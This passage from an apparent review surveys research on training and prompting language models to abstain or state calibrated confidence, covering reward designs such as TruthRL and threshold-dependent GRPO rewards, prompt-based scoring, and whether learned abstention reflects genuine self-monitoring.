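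The paper calls this behavioural calibration, but the behaviour comes from the rule. The rule also worked well when the confidence came from the critic, a network that learns during training to predict each attempt's reward. The critic's AUROC was 0.88 on the same problems. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts that was not used in training, the AUROC was 0.73 for the critic and 0.70 for stated confidence.

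### Rewarding abstention at a fixed price

Developers can also reward the decision to answer or abstain. TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues (2025), gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. A model maximizes this reward by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Reinforced Hesitation, by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), trains a separate model for each size of penalty. According to Moon, these specialized models beat an outside confidence rule when penalties were high, while a single model that read the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly.

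A drawback of a fixed reward for abstaining is that the model gets the same reward for every "I don't know", however likely it was to answer correctly. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 (8B) answer questions using supplied documents, then sampled more responses to the questions on which it had abstained. When the model did answer, it was wrong nearly every time on many of these questions, but it was right more than half the time on others, and almost always on a few.

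One method makes the reward for abstaining depend on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. Suppose the model answers a question four times and abstains on its other attempts. Abstaining earns about −0.31 if three of the answers are right and one is wrong, and about +0.31 if one is right and three are wrong. On three datasets, models trained this way gave fewer wrong answers than those using competing methods. But because the reward depends on the model's success rate on each question, it could teach the model a detailed record of which questions it tends to get right just as well as it could teach self-monitoring.

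### Putting the threshold in the prompt

A model trained with one fixed penalty for errors can't adapt to a user who needs more certainty. Wu and colleagues therefore first tried stating a random confidence threshold, t, in each training prompt and setting the penalty for errors to t/(1 − t). The model learned to abstain, but at much the same rate whatever the threshold, and too often even when the threshold was zero. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning so many policies at once, and switched to having the model state its confidence.

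He and colleagues traced the failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. For each of several responses to the same question, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It reinforces the responses for which the result is positive. Suppose four responses are wrong and four abstain, which scores 0. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%, so the wrong responses fall 0.5 points below the average at the first threshold and 4.5 below at the second. The standard deviations are also 0.5 and 4.5, so the result is −1 both times, and the push towards abstaining is the same at either threshold.

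Only groups containing all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep any information about the size of the penalty. Such groups were rare, so He and colleagues removed the division. This let the huge penalties at high thresholds dominate training, so the researchers also multiplied every reward by (1 − t)ᵇ and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 9 at the start of training. By the end, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The ratio stays the same, so answering is still worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

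They trained two Qwen3 models with this method on mathematics problems and modified HotpotQA. Across eight datasets, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL or with Wu and colleagues' original method hardly changed their behaviour between thresholds. The new method reduced ability only slightly. When the smaller model had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after training for correctness alone.

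This is good evidence that training can teach one model to vary its decisions with the stakes. However, 81% is below the 90% that the strictest prompt specified, and the method failed on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, both models scored below zero on average, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

He et al. also compared their method with RLCR plus an outside rule. On their simpler score, averaged over ten thresholds, RLCR with the rule did better for the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and worse for the larger one (0.236 against 0.261). Each result comes from a single training run, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

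They report a clearer advantage in how far accuracy fell short of the threshold. This shortfall averaged 0.090 for the smaller RLCR model and 0.013 for theirs. But the measure counts accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing. If the rule withheld every answer at the 90% threshold and accuracy met all the lower thresholds, the average shortfall would be 0.9/10, or 0.090. The RLCR model had exactly that shortfall on four of the eight datasets. Most of the gap may therefore be a penalty for answering nothing at the 90% threshold.

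### Thresholds that were not in training

A model that compares its confidence with the stated threshold should also be able to handle thresholds it wasn't trained on. He et al. trained on nearly every whole-percentage threshold up to 90%, so they could test only slightly higher ones. On competition mathematics problems, the smaller model kept abstaining more often as the threshold rose from 91% to 95%.

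Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B at more widely spaced thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. The model answered only 2.0 percentage points fewer trivia questions at 85% than at 65%. A control model, trained on the same prompts with a reward that ignored the stated threshold, answered 2.2 points fewer. Making the reward depend on the threshold therefore did not make the model respond to it more.

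One likely reason is that Terven and colleagues used the reward that He and colleagues use only at the end of training, when b is 1. Under that reward, a right answer earns exactly one point more than a wrong one at every threshold, so, as Terven and colleagues point out, a group in which every response is an answer provides no information about the threshold. When He and colleagues kept b at 1 throughout training, their model also failed to distinguish thresholds. Terven and colleagues' runs were also much smaller, with about 500 questions each.

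Their training made the model more careful overall. The table shows trivia results averaged over the two test thresholds. At threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and an abstention scores 0.

| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning on the decision | 28% | 22% | +0.009 |
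| Outside rule using the original model's judgement | 20% | 23% | +0.024 |
| Outside rule using a trained judge | 31% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

The original model's judgement is the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, adjusted to match past results. The judge is a copy of the same model, trained separately on 8,000 labelled answers, while the model that wrote the answers stayed unchanged. The judge gave the best results, but it had its own training data and took far fewer resources to train, so the comparison is a practical one. On a second dataset of search questions, all four methods scored below zero.

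Moon's attempt to train OLMo's decisions shows that such training can fail to teach a model to follow the threshold. After training at 50% and 90%, OLMo answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the unseen threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. After training at four thresholds (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%), it mostly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. It answered 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at the unseen 75%, and at every unseen threshold the share it answered fell between the shares at the neighbouring thresholds. That version also had 50% more training examples, which may account for some of the improvement. At 75%, its score was still no better than if it had abstained on every question.

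### Changing only the prompt

Prompting can achieve some of this without training. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that asks for a confidence rating with each answer, states how answers are scored, and gives five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns only when p is above 70%.

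After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. An outside rule that used stated confidence to keep the same number of answers did slightly better, withholding 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. But across three models, the gap between the share of wrong answers withheld and the share of right ones withheld was on average 28.7% larger with the prompt than with the best outside rule.

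Simply telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain worked much less reliably. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of the questions, and Llama 3 (8B) answered just 0.2%. When Zong and colleagues removed parts of their prompt, they found that the payoff for abstaining influenced the decision most, and that asking for a confidence rating kept the models from abstaining indiscriminately.

That second finding matters for confidence training because a rating may help a model decide when it writes both in the same response. Moon's confidence-trained Qwen made its decisions without first stating a number. Giving this prompt to a model before and after RLCR training would show whether a more accurate rating leads to better decisions. The prompt must stay the same because its wording alone can change how often a model abstains.

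### Whether rewarded abstention is self-monitoring

A model rewarded for abstaining may learn to decline certain types of question, just as a monkey can decline the right trials because certain stimuli have rarely earned it food. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for refusing unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing. The model's refusal rate on these questions rose from 52% to 68%, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly. But the unanswerable questions lacked information that any reader would need, so the model could have learned to recognise them without assessing its own knowledge.

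Showing that a model follows a threshold doesn't answer the objection. If the model answers a question at a 50% threshold but abstains on the same question at 90%, the type of question can't be the only influence on its decision. But the model could have learned a typical success rate for each type and compared that with the threshold. It would then have real control over when it answers, but that control would be based on success rates that an outsider could also record.

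Moon tested the objection more directly by training a second version of each model on the other model's estimates, while keeping the number of questions it learned to answer the same. If a model's abstention depends on its own strengths and weaknesses, it should learn better from its own estimates, but OLMo did not. OLMo's abstentions were better than a rule based on the dataset, the subject and the fame of the entity, but no better than one based on how often other models got the question right. Moon therefore describes what OLMo learned as a sense of which questions are difficult, rather than as self-knowledge.

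Qwen's own estimates did work better, by 0.020 points per question, so its decisions depended on something specific to Qwen. This could be its internal state or finer features of questions that Qwen in particular tends to get wrong.

The prompt's wording also had too much influence. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions OLMo answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%. That instruction changes neither the model's knowledge nor the stakes, so the learned abstention must have depended heavily on the form of the training prompts.

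OLMo also had to decide before it had written an answer. It chose nearly as well as an outside rule based on the model's assessment of whether it knew the answer, but clearly worse than a rule based on its judgement of a finished answer. Gemma's evaluation of an answer likewise forms only once the answer is complete. A model trained to decide at the start of its response may therefore have little except the question on which to base its decision.

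The models in He and colleagues' study work through a problem before deciding whether to answer, so they could use signs that a particular attempt is failing. On competition problems, as the threshold rose from low levels, the smaller model's wrong answers fell sharply while its right ones hardly changed. Self-monitoring would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of declining the hardest problems. The researchers sampled 1,024 responses to each problem at each threshold, which should be enough to tell the two apart. On problems that the model solves about half the time, they could compare its reasoning when it abstained with its reasoning when it answered. If it abstains mainly after faulty reasoning, the problem's difficulty can't explain the abstentions.
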